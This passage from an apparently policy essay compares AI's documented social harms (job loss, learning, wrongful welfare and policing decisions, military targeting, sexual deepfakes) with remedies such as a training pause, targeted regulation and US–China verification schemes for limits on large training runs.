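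US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which rules out mass unemployment from AI but little else. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because the workforce shrank by about 178,000. Official figures don't count graduates who give up looking for a first job as unemployed.

Job displacement probably depends on frontier progress more than any other harm considered here, since each improvement adds tasks that AI can do. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's forecast that AI could displace about 9% of workers. Goldman expects many of the layoffs to come during a recession, because companies have historically saved automation cuts for downturns. If that is right, today's low job losses are a poor guide to the next few years.

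A slower release of AI would mostly replace the same tasks later, but fewer people would have to find new work at once. Displacing 9% of workers over 15 years means 0.6% a year, which a healthy labour market can absorb. Over three years it means 3% a year. Some of the losses also persist. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over were suffering most.

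### Learning

Research on AI in education includes experiments with a control group, which the other subjects mostly lack, but very few of them. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University keep a repository of research on AI in schools, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. In their review that November, they found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, about 3%. Of the 868 papers in the latest batch, 201 were experiments or close to it, and 32 provided that level of evidence.

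The clearest numbers among the 52 come from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse than students who had never had it when they later sat an exam without it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the loss in the exam. The experiment covered one school and a handful of sessions, so it can't show the effects of using a chatbot for years.

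A study of an American mathematics platform, which Walker and colleagues describe, comes closer to everyday behaviour. Some of the platform's problems were plain text that students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others used graphs and were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on them in supervised tests. The researchers could not see who used AI, but it is hard to think of another reason why students' practice and results on the two kinds of problem would have diverged just then.

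In other experiments, however, American college students who used general-purpose chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. Several other studies of AI tutors and hint systems found no benefit over ordinary materials. So the harm depends on how students use a chatbot. Letting it produce the work tends to reduce learning, while asking it to explain the material sometimes improves it. *AI is in nearly every classroom*, an article from the same Stanford centre, cites a similar finding from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that gains made with AI often disappear and sometimes reverse once students lose access to it.

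The evidence is weakest on the size of the harm. Only five of the new studies took place in American schools, and none followed students long enough to show lasting damage. Nobody knows what share of homework chatbots now write, or how much students would have learned by doing it themselves.

Products already on sale cause this harm, and better models will extend it to assignments that involve reading graphs. A slower release would have helped schools somewhat. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the middle of a school year without warning teachers, who had to redesign assignments while students were already using it. But a tool that writes passable essays would have tempted students just as much in 2025 as it did in 2022.

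### Wrongful decisions in welfare, policing and hiring

The best figures on wrongful automated decisions come from a scandal that predates ChatGPT. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud by people claiming benefits. The state later reviewed the accusations and found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part.

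The MiDAS figures are rare evidence because they come from an official count with a known denominator and a comparison group. The difference of 41 percentage points roughly measures the harm done by removing people from the decision, although the staff may have handled different kinds of cases. One could object that MiDAS followed fixed rules and would hardly count as AI today.

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help select parents for fraud checks on childcare benefits, and the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The harm is beyond dispute, but the model was only one cause. Dutch law let officials demand years of benefits back over small mistakes, and these demands ruined people.

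The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after facial recognition software matched them to a suspect. Officers had often skipped basic checks, such as asking for an alibi. Each case is well documented and the cause is clear. But eight is a minimum, because many police departments don't disclose when they use the software. Nobody can calculate an error rate, either, without knowing how many searches police run. Witnesses also pick out innocent people, so the software's errors should be compared with the mistakes police would have made using other methods.

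In hiring, much of the evidence about real employers still consists of allegations. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, claiming that its screening tools rejected him because of his age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim but did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. When simulated AI recommendations were severely biased, people followed them in about 90% of cases. This is a reason to doubt that human review will catch a machine's mistakes. The experiment does not measure how biased real products are, because the researchers invented the recommendations.

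Old, simple software did most of the damage that investigators have documented, so frontier progress is not the main cause. Cheaper, more capable models could still add to the damage by letting agencies automate decisions that used to require a person.

Haste clearly matters, though it is the haste of the agencies that buy the software. Amsterdam, by contrast, spent years trying to make a model for detecting welfare fraud fair before testing it on real applications in 2023. New biases appeared, and the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city dropped it.

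### Military targeting

When AI helps choose a target, the worst outcome is that civilians die, and armies keep secret the records that would show AI's role.

Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that the new machinery produced 100 in a day. Faster target selection removes a limit on how much an air force can bomb, so AI could plausibly increase civilian deaths even if it made no more mistakes than human analysts.

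The most serious claims concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that its users knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. If the first two figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. It is not known how many of them Israel attacked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers were anonymous, and no outsider has inspected the software.

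Even if every detail is true, other decisions contributed to the deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war, Israeli commanders authorized officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. Under rules that loose, analysts working without AI would also have killed many civilians, though perhaps more slowly.

A few reports connect a particular tool to a particular attack. In April 2025 the New York Times described an AI tool for analysing phone calls that helped Israel find the approximate location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. The strikes that killed him on October 31, 2023, also killed more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths. The tool seems to have worked as its users intended, and people made the decision to bomb a crowded neighbourhood.

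The American evidence is thinner. In March 2026 the US commander in the war with Iran confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift through data, and said that humans made the final decisions. On the first day of that war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated intelligence about the site. Critics suspect that AI passed on the old data without anyone checking it, but this is unproven.

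Supporters of military AI argue that better information saves civilians by making strikes more precise. That may be true in some cases, but the evidence for it has the same gap as the evidence for the accusations against military AI. To measure either effect, investigators would need logs of many strikes, with and without AI, and a reliable count of the dead.

Israel's systems predate today's frontier models, but armed forces are now adopting those models too. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days of release leaves little time for testing, so this harm could grow with frontier progress, and haste could make it worse. But the Israeli officers described haste in the army's own checks, which allowed 20 seconds per name. Those checks would not become more careful if a company released its software a year later.

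### How the harms compare

The table lists harms from best to least supported, though the order in the middle is debatable. Harm to jobs ranks above harm from chatbots because the data are much better, although a jury might find the chatbot transcripts more convincing than any regression. Scale refers to how many people the evidence suggests are affected, not how severely.

| Harm | Strength of evidence | Scale | Reversibility |
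|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Sexual deepfakes** | Strong: the images exist and their origin is often known | Large: over a million children in 11 countries in a year | Low: anyone can keep and repost a copy |
| **2. Wrongful decisions** | Strong for older welfare systems, weak for hiring | Large: tens of thousands of people in each of the worst scandals | Mixed: agencies can repay money, but not lost homes or years |
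| **3. Learning** | Moderate: good experiments, but few and short | Possibly very large, with unknown lasting effects | High if schools notice early |
| **4. Jobs** | Moderate on the fall in young people's employment, weak on AI as its cause | Possibly large, mostly among young workers so far | Partial: most people find other work, some at lasting cost |
| **5. Chatbots, self-harm and delusions** | Strong on bad responses, weak on how many deaths they caused | Unknown: a small number of documented deaths among a billion users | None for deaths, partial for delusions |
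| **6. Military targeting** | Strong on the use of AI, weak on the deaths it added | Unknown, possibly thousands | None for deaths |

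## Whether a pause would correct the harms, and whether rules could do it instead

If developers paused training, more than a billion people could still use today's AI models. Halting deployment would remove the models' benefits along with their harms. Governments can also address the harms directly by setting rules for how products must behave, letting injured people sue, and enforcing existing laws.

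Whether a pause or rules would work depends on the harm. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake wrongs a particular person, usually with an identifiable product. When someone loses a job to AI, it is often because the AI works as its makers advertised.

### Deepfakes through each remedy

A training pause would do nothing about sexual deepfakes, however long it lasted, because free models that anyone can download already make them well.

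Halting a single product can help. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over its sexualised images, then restored access within a month, after X promised better safeguards. But a government cannot block a model that runs on a person's own computer. Halting every image generator would also take a useful tool from millions of people who have never used one to make fake nude images.

Laws against sexual deepfakes are a better remedy for them than a pause. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Older laws can work too. San Francisco's city attorney used them in 2024 to sue 16 "undressing" websites, and by the following summer ten had gone offline or stopped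 serving Californians.

The removal rule is weak against fakes made in bulk, because a victim has to find each picture and ask for its removal. At the height of the episode, Grok was posting about 190 sexualised images a minute, though not all of them showed real people. At that rate it would have posted about 547,000 more before the first 48-hour deadline passed. Stopping the images at the source takes a rule about the product, such as a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A country can adopt such a ban without losing any ground in its race with China. The European Union agreed on one in May 2026, with a compliance deadline of December 2.

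### Job loss through each remedy

A training pause could do more for workers, whose jobs do depend on how fast frontier models improve. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace about 9% of workers. If that happened over three years, the annual rate would be 3% of workers. If a six-month pause stretched the same displacement over three and a half years, the rate would fall to about 2.6%. The true effect would be smaller, because employers are still learning to use the models they have and would keep doing so during the pause.

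Halting deployment would protect more jobs, but it would also take AI away from occupations where it mainly assists people and employment is not falling.

Product rules and lawsuits hardly apply. A model that writes good code has no defect to repair, and a graduate whom nobody hired would struggle to prove that AI was the reason.

That leaves economic policy. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested several measures meant to slow job losses without slowing AI: better government statistics on displacement, wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and training grants. It also suggested long-term income support, paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

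Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. The United States ran a small version for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Economists who compared workers on either side of the age limit found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the next few years. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

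Wage insurance and incentives against layoffs protect people who already have jobs, but the clearest decline so far is in the hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds. Rewarding companies for keeping their current staff could even lead them to take on fewer beginners. A subsidy for hiring and training young workers would fit the evidence better.

For the other harms, the remedies compare roughly as follows:

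| Harm | Six-month training pause | Halting the product | A rule aimed at the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful decisions** | Almost no effect, since old software did most of the damage | Stops the program's errors, but staff make errors too | No penalty before a hearing, and published error rates |
| **Learning** | No effect on homework that chatbots can already do | Works in the classroom, hardly at home | Supervised exams, and school chatbots that give hints instead of answers |
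| **Chatbots and self-harm** | No effect on models already in use | Protects some users and takes help away from others | Tests on long conversations before release, age checks, liability |
| **Military targeting** | Little effect, since armies keep the models they have | Requires an army to restrain itself | Minimum review times, and logs that investigators can inspect |

A training pause would do little to correct any of the harms in these rows. It would help most with jobs, but even there it would change the annual rate only modestly.

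### What would anyone do with the extra time?

Amodei says that proposals to pause AI always faced the question of "what would you do with the extra time". His answer is to study how models misbehave and how to prevent it. Social harms need a different answer, because many of them persist for reasons other than a lack of time.

Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 and Trump signed it 11 months later, while AI companies trained new models at full speed. Reviving wage insurance would require a vote in Congress and funding. Neither measure requires a scientific discovery, and pausing AI development for six months would not produce a majority for either. A pause creates political will only if it lasts until lawmakers act, as the pause in Sanders's data-centre bill would.

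Some of the work of correcting harms is slow. Engineers and regulators need years to write technical standards for testing hiring software or medical AI. Measuring whether chatbots damage learning takes at least a school year, which is longer than the pause proposed in 2023.

Research on suicide is slower still. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots raised that rate by a fifth, a year-long randomised trial would need about three million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could run such a trial, and it would be hard to defend ethically. Researchers could instead link chatbot companies' records to death records, with strict privacy protections. A pause would not give them access to that data, but lawmakers could require it now.

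The one good argument for slowing down here is that evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. The records in the Danish study of chatbots and employment, for example, are already two years old. If models improved more slowly, studies would still be relevant when researchers published them. But running an experiment over a school year, analyzing it and changing the curriculum would take two years or more. Slower development over that period could plausibly help, but a six-month pause would be too short.

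### How a pause can misfire

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped spread fears of an AI catastrophe, has since examined when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. Those people are already dying of disease and old age, which advanced AI might cure. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. In many of his models, the best policy still includes a short pause, of months or a few years, late in development, when testers can examine a system that is nearly ready.

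Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, one of which is coming too early. If companies had stopped in 2023 and nothing had happened, the public might have refused a second pause when it mattered more. Supporters answer that this may have been true in 2023 but is no longer true in 2026. A pause to correct existing harms can't be called premature, because the harms have already arrived, but if it ended with deepfakes and bad chatbots still in place, it would discredit the idea of pausing just as thoroughly.

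Governments might also exempt national security work from a pause. Researchers and chips could then move from civilian products to military ones, where outsiders see much less. A pause meant to correct existing harms could therefore worsen one of them, military targeting. Work could also move to less careful companies or countries.

Supporters of a pause reply that these are descriptions of a failed pause, and that a complete one would cover the military and other countries too. This reply is too easy, because a government can only choose a policy that might lead to a complete pause. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of an earlier online debate, makes the same point against people who want a national pause as a stopgap until the world agrees to one. They have to say whether a national pause would still be worth having if the world never agreed.

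Chips and methods may also keep improving during a pause. When it ends, companies could use all the improvements at once, and models would advance suddenly rather than gradually. That could be worse for workers than no pause. A government could reduce the danger by also limiting the growth of computing power, or by lifting the pause in stages.

Bostrom also warns that a pause would prolong people's exposure to the flaws of current AI, which better AI might fix. Whether it would do so depends on how the law is written. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly improved ChatGPT's responses to people in crisis. A law that froze every model would have blocked that update, but a pause that covered only more capable models would have allowed it.

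He also fears that enforcing a pause would require an oppressive system of control, or that a temporary pause would become permanent. His critics answer the first fear better than the second. They point out that governments control nuclear material without having become totalitarian, and they argue that a serious pause should last until people agree it is safe to continue.

Bostrom finds one version of a pause relatively attractive, in which a leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new bureaucracy, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But it would do little for someone whose ex-boyfriend could keep using an image model he has already downloaded.

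### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

If rules suit most of these harms better than a pause does, competition still matters because it might prevent governments from passing those rules. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that competition has been doing this since 2022. Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, because each extra month of speed protects it more than any rule could. When rivals all believe this, they are all exposed to the dangers they stopped regulating.

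In Abiri's account, the belief depends on three assumptions, and all of them are false:

1. **Speed produces a lasting lead.** He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. **Rules slow innovation substantially.** He answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD".
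3. **Deregulated speed makes a country safer overall.** He answers that it spreads tools for disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

Abiri's first answer is roughly right, since better measurements also put the lead in models at months rather than years. His second claims too much. Tesla earned billions by selling emissions credits to other carmakers, but both it and BYD also received generous public support. He has better evidence in a review of research on environmental rules, which found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. However, Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of apps out of Google's store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared were probably no loss, but with a fall that large, it is hard to say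 the law slowed developers only a little.

The third answer is the most persuasive, at least for dangers that cross borders. A rule that stops an American model from helping someone make a pathogen protects Americans even if China has no similar rule.

### Where the race has weakened regulation

Much of what has happened in Washington fits Abiri's account. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. But the Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1.

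The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted, or overridden, where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

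The industry has also had mixed results. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that technology companies lost the fight over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut. Elon Musk's xAI failed to persuade a district court to suspend a California law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data. The company appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold the decision.

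The pressure seems to have worked in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to check it for discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Local businesses had also lobbied against the original law, so the race with China was only part of the reason for the change.

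Congress may still decide how far states can regulate AI. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and banned state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. The sponsors' current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the organisations that use AI. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum that states could exceed. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork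 of state laws will continue even if the new Congress passes a federal standard.

Europe has delayed some of its AI rules without repealing them. The EU AI Act's strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. More than 40 heads of European companies had asked for a two-year pause in the regulation. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the requirements until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. One reason was fear of falling behind. Another was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which is a reasonable ground for delay. The act's bans stayed in force, and the same agreement added the ban on sexual deepfakes.

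Colorado and the EU both weakened or postponed rules that protect people from wrongful automated decisions. Simple software causes most of that harm, so the rules set back most in the name of competition were those least relevant to the contest over frontier AI.

### Rules that governments adopted anyway

States also passed rules at the height of the race. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois passed a third law in 2026. Anthropic supported all three. None of them covers ordinary harms to users, but a separate California law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, addresses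 some of these harms. It requires a procedure for users who mention suicide and lets injured people sue.

China's own rules are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that regulation means losing to China. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the Chinese public. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry labels, some visible and some hidden in the file. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. They prohibit virtual partners for minors, and the draft also proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

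Abiri's title describes the American executive branch much better than it describes China. Beijing added rules for consumer AI while Chinese companies were closing the gap with American ones.

China's example has limits as an argument for regulation, however. Some of its rules exist to censor political speech, outsiders know little about how well officials enforce the rest, and the rules do not bind people abroad who download Chinese models. But the example still contradicts the claim that a country cannot regulate chatbots and compete at the same time.

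### What regulation costs in speed

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated the cost of safety rules. He supposed that testing a model for catastrophic risks would cost a company about $25 million, while training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that safety advocates might ask for next. If America began with ten times as much computing power as China, rules that cost 2% would reduce its advantage to 9.8 times. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, had already argued that tests were too cheap, compared with training, to slow innovation.

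Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing is worth one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, a 2% cost would then set America back three to six days (log₁₀ 1.02 × 365 or 730). If he were wrong by a factor of ten and the rules cost 20%, America would lose one to two months, which would matter when its lead is perhaps three months. Allowing companies to sell advanced chips freely to China would matter far more. Alexander cites an estimate that it could reduce America's computing advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold, a loss of 8 to 17 months by the same conversion.

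*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* agrees with most of this but objects that the direct cost of compliance is the wrong measure. Facebook's roughly 2,000 legal staff make up only about 2.5% of its workforce, but the essay argues that they slow the business by far more than that, because everyone else has to wait for them and work around them. The essay doesn't measure the slowdown, but the mechanism is familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation, and it makes Alexander's 1% look like a minimum.

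Over successive models, delaying each release shrinks a lead less than pausing training for the same length of time. Suppose each model must wait 30 days for tests before release, while its developer carries on training the next one. Every release arrives 30 days later than it would have, but the delay does not accumulate, so the lead shrinks by 30 days only once. If the rule instead stopped training for 30 days before each new model, the delay would grow by 30 days each time.

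Alexander's argument gives less support to rules that address present harms. His low estimate covers only rules for a few giant developers. He thinks laws like Colorado's original one could set the US back more against China, because they impose paperwork on every school, hospital and small business that uses AI, and he expects China to be strongest at putting AI to use. He gives no figure for this and says it would be hard to measure. The GDPR's effect on apps suggests he is right to worry about broad rules.

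Rules against present harms do not have to be broad. Lawmakers could ban apps that undress people in photos, require tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, and forbid welfare agencies to cut off benefits before a hearing, all without placing any duty on a factory that uses AI to schedule repairs. Requiring a yearly assessment for every organisation that uses AI would affect that factory too. Someone worried about competition with China therefore has a reason to prefer narrow rules, but not to oppose all rules.

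Both essays also raise the concern that regulation grows. *Contra Scott* cites finance after 2008 and aviation after September 11 as cases where sensible rules created an apparatus that keeps expanding. Those examples fit Alexander's view better, because in both cases governments expanded the rules after a disaster. He argues that modest rules now would make an AI disaster, and the panic after it, less likely.

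## Whether rival powers could agree to slow down and check each other

Mike Johnson's warning that China would overtake America applies only to a pause that America makes alone. If the race is an assurance game, a mutual pause can hold as long as each side trusts the other, and that trust depends on what each can see the other doing. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear and biological weapons, and the results differed greatly between the two.

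### Three Cold War precedents

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, said it would stop testing if others did too. The United States and Britain completed their own tests first, and by early November all three had stopped. They signed no treaty and had no inspectors. Each side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from the radioactive debris, but a small underground one looked much like an earthquake. Scientists at Los Alamos took advantage of the uncertainty about small explosions to run about three dozen experiments with nuclear yields so tiny that American officials did not count them as tests.

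The moratorium lasted 34 months. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with almost no warning, and within about ten weeks it had exploded more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever made. It had prepared while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. The United States answered with an underground test two weeks later, but it needed until April 1962 to start a new series in the atmosphere, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months.

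A training pause would closely resemble this. Rivals would detect the largest training runs but miss the small experiments, and whoever had the next run ready would gain most when the pause collapsed. Still, an informal pause between bitter enemies lasted nearly six times as long as the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, partly because his advisers thought the weapons unreliable and partly because America had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in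 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to America, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban strongly supports the view of NIPP, a think tank that expects Beijing to cheat on any AI treaty. But the cheating gained the Soviet Union very little. Its nuclear arsenal already served every purpose it found for biological weapons, and the only people known to have died from the Sverdlovsk anthrax were its own citizens. Frontier AI, like biological weapons, is easy to hide in part, but it is far more useful to its owner, so America would risk more by trusting an unverified promise. An app that undresses people in photographs is more like biological weapons, because a country that bans it gives up nothing of value even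 if its rival does not ban it.

Restraint held in the third case, atmospheric nuclear testing. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that America would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to inspect them. Each side could check for banned tests from its own territory, and had little to gain from cheating because it could still test bombs legally underground. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

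The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty corrected an existing harm even though the arms race continued. Fallout had been putting radioactive strontium into children's teeth, and levels fell once most testing moved underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode more than a thousand bombs. People who want rules for chatbots and deepfakes are asking for roughly the same thing, that governments protect people from a by-product of the race without having to settle the race itself.

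### What inspectors could see

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A model is hard to count because it is a file that fits on a few hard drives. The machines that train the largest models are much easier to count, and most proposals for verification start with them.

The most thorough survey is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative inventions, provided they spent heavily on new equipment.

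If the United States and China agreed to train no model above a certain size, each would begin by declaring its AI chips. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the declarations with production and sales records. This check would be weakest for chips already in circulation, because smugglers have moved some to China without leaving accurate records.

Next, inspectors would look for undeclared data centres. Satellite images can show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but it is hard to count what is inside from them, so inspectors would have to go in. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Inner Mongolia site was about four times their lowest.

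The hardest step for inspectors is telling training apart from ordinary use, because data centres would still be serving customers during a training pause. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a user's question, so inspectors could measure or limit the traffic between groups. Newer training methods make the two harder to distinguish, because a model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does in ordinary use.

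One way for rivals to check each other is to record what their AI chips compute and rerun samples of it. A tamper-resistant device logs a coded fingerprint of the data going in and out of the chips, and the company declares which computation produced it. Inspectors then pick segments at random, rerun them on a computer both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If 1% of the segments were secretly part of a banned training run, checking 300 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors don't need to see the rest, which helps companies protect trade secrets. The method works only if the device records everything and nobody has unmonitored chips elsewhere.

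*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends overlapping methods: security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. A large secret project needs many engineers, and any of them might talk. But relying on insiders can be slow. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for about 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons before a senior defector described it.

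### What they would miss

A rough calculation suggests that a training run would have to be much larger than GPT-4's to be hard to hide. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 5,800 of them could complete that training in 100 days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 8 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. A run 50 times larger would need about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 300,000 American homes use.

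A rival could fairly easily repeat the training of GPT-4 in secret today, but would struggle to hide a 400-megawatt run. Hiding it would get easier as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the 400-megawatt run would shrink to about 130 megawatts after one year, 44 after two and 15 after three. Inspectors cannot see a better algorithm in a researcher's head, and AI systems that help with research could speed up the decline.

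An agreement could lower the permitted size every year, but inspectors would then have to visit far more places. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which use about as much electricity as 20 homes. Monitoring clusters that small would bring inspectors into universities and small companies. Stolen models would be even harder to police, because a country that copied a rival's best model could run it on chips it had declared for something else.

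This makes a verified pause on the largest training runs plausible for a few years and increasingly doubtful after that. A few years would be enough for Amodei, who hopes for one or two years, but not for people who want a permanent ban.

Nobody has built a system for verifying an AI slowdown, so estimates of how long it would take are rough. Inspections can start quickly when both sides know what to count. In 1988, American and Soviet inspectors began visiting missile sites a month after the treaty on medium-range missiles took effect. But the monitoring network for the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests was still incomplete 25 years later. For AI, governments could exchange chip inventories and site visits within months of a decision. Secure monitoring devices would probably take a year or more to design and test, because each side would expect the other to tamper with them. Building monitoring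 features into new chips would take longer, because chip design alone can take two or three years. Chips with these features would then spread fast. If the world's stock of AI computing doubles every year, chips made in the latest two years account for three-quarters of it.

Governments could begin most of this work without agreeing to slow down. If they wait until they want a pause, they will have to rely on mutual trust for its first year or two.

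### Promises that need no inspectors

An agreement about social harms is much easier. If China promises to keep sexual chatbots away from children, breaking the promise would expose Chinese children to them without giving China a lead over America. The same goes for an American promise on deepfakes. Neither government has much reason to cheat, so neither needs to inspect the other's data centres.

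China and the United States already cooperate on drug crime. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that their police forces have jointly solved several cases involving new psychoactive substances and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Similar cooperation could help find people who run websites from abroad that use AI to undress people in photos, or remove the same faked image from American and Chinese platforms.

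Exports are the exception, because a country might protect its own children and still profit from selling a harmful chatbot abroad. But the importing country can test the chatbot itself, and can fine or block the seller, without learning how it was trained. This works badly for models that people download and run on their own computers, though a company has to release such a model publicly, so everyone can see the release.

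Each country benefits from these rules even if others don't adopt them, so it can adopt them without an agreement. An agreement would mainly help with offenders who operate across borders and make it harder for companies to say that their foreign rivals face no such rules.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

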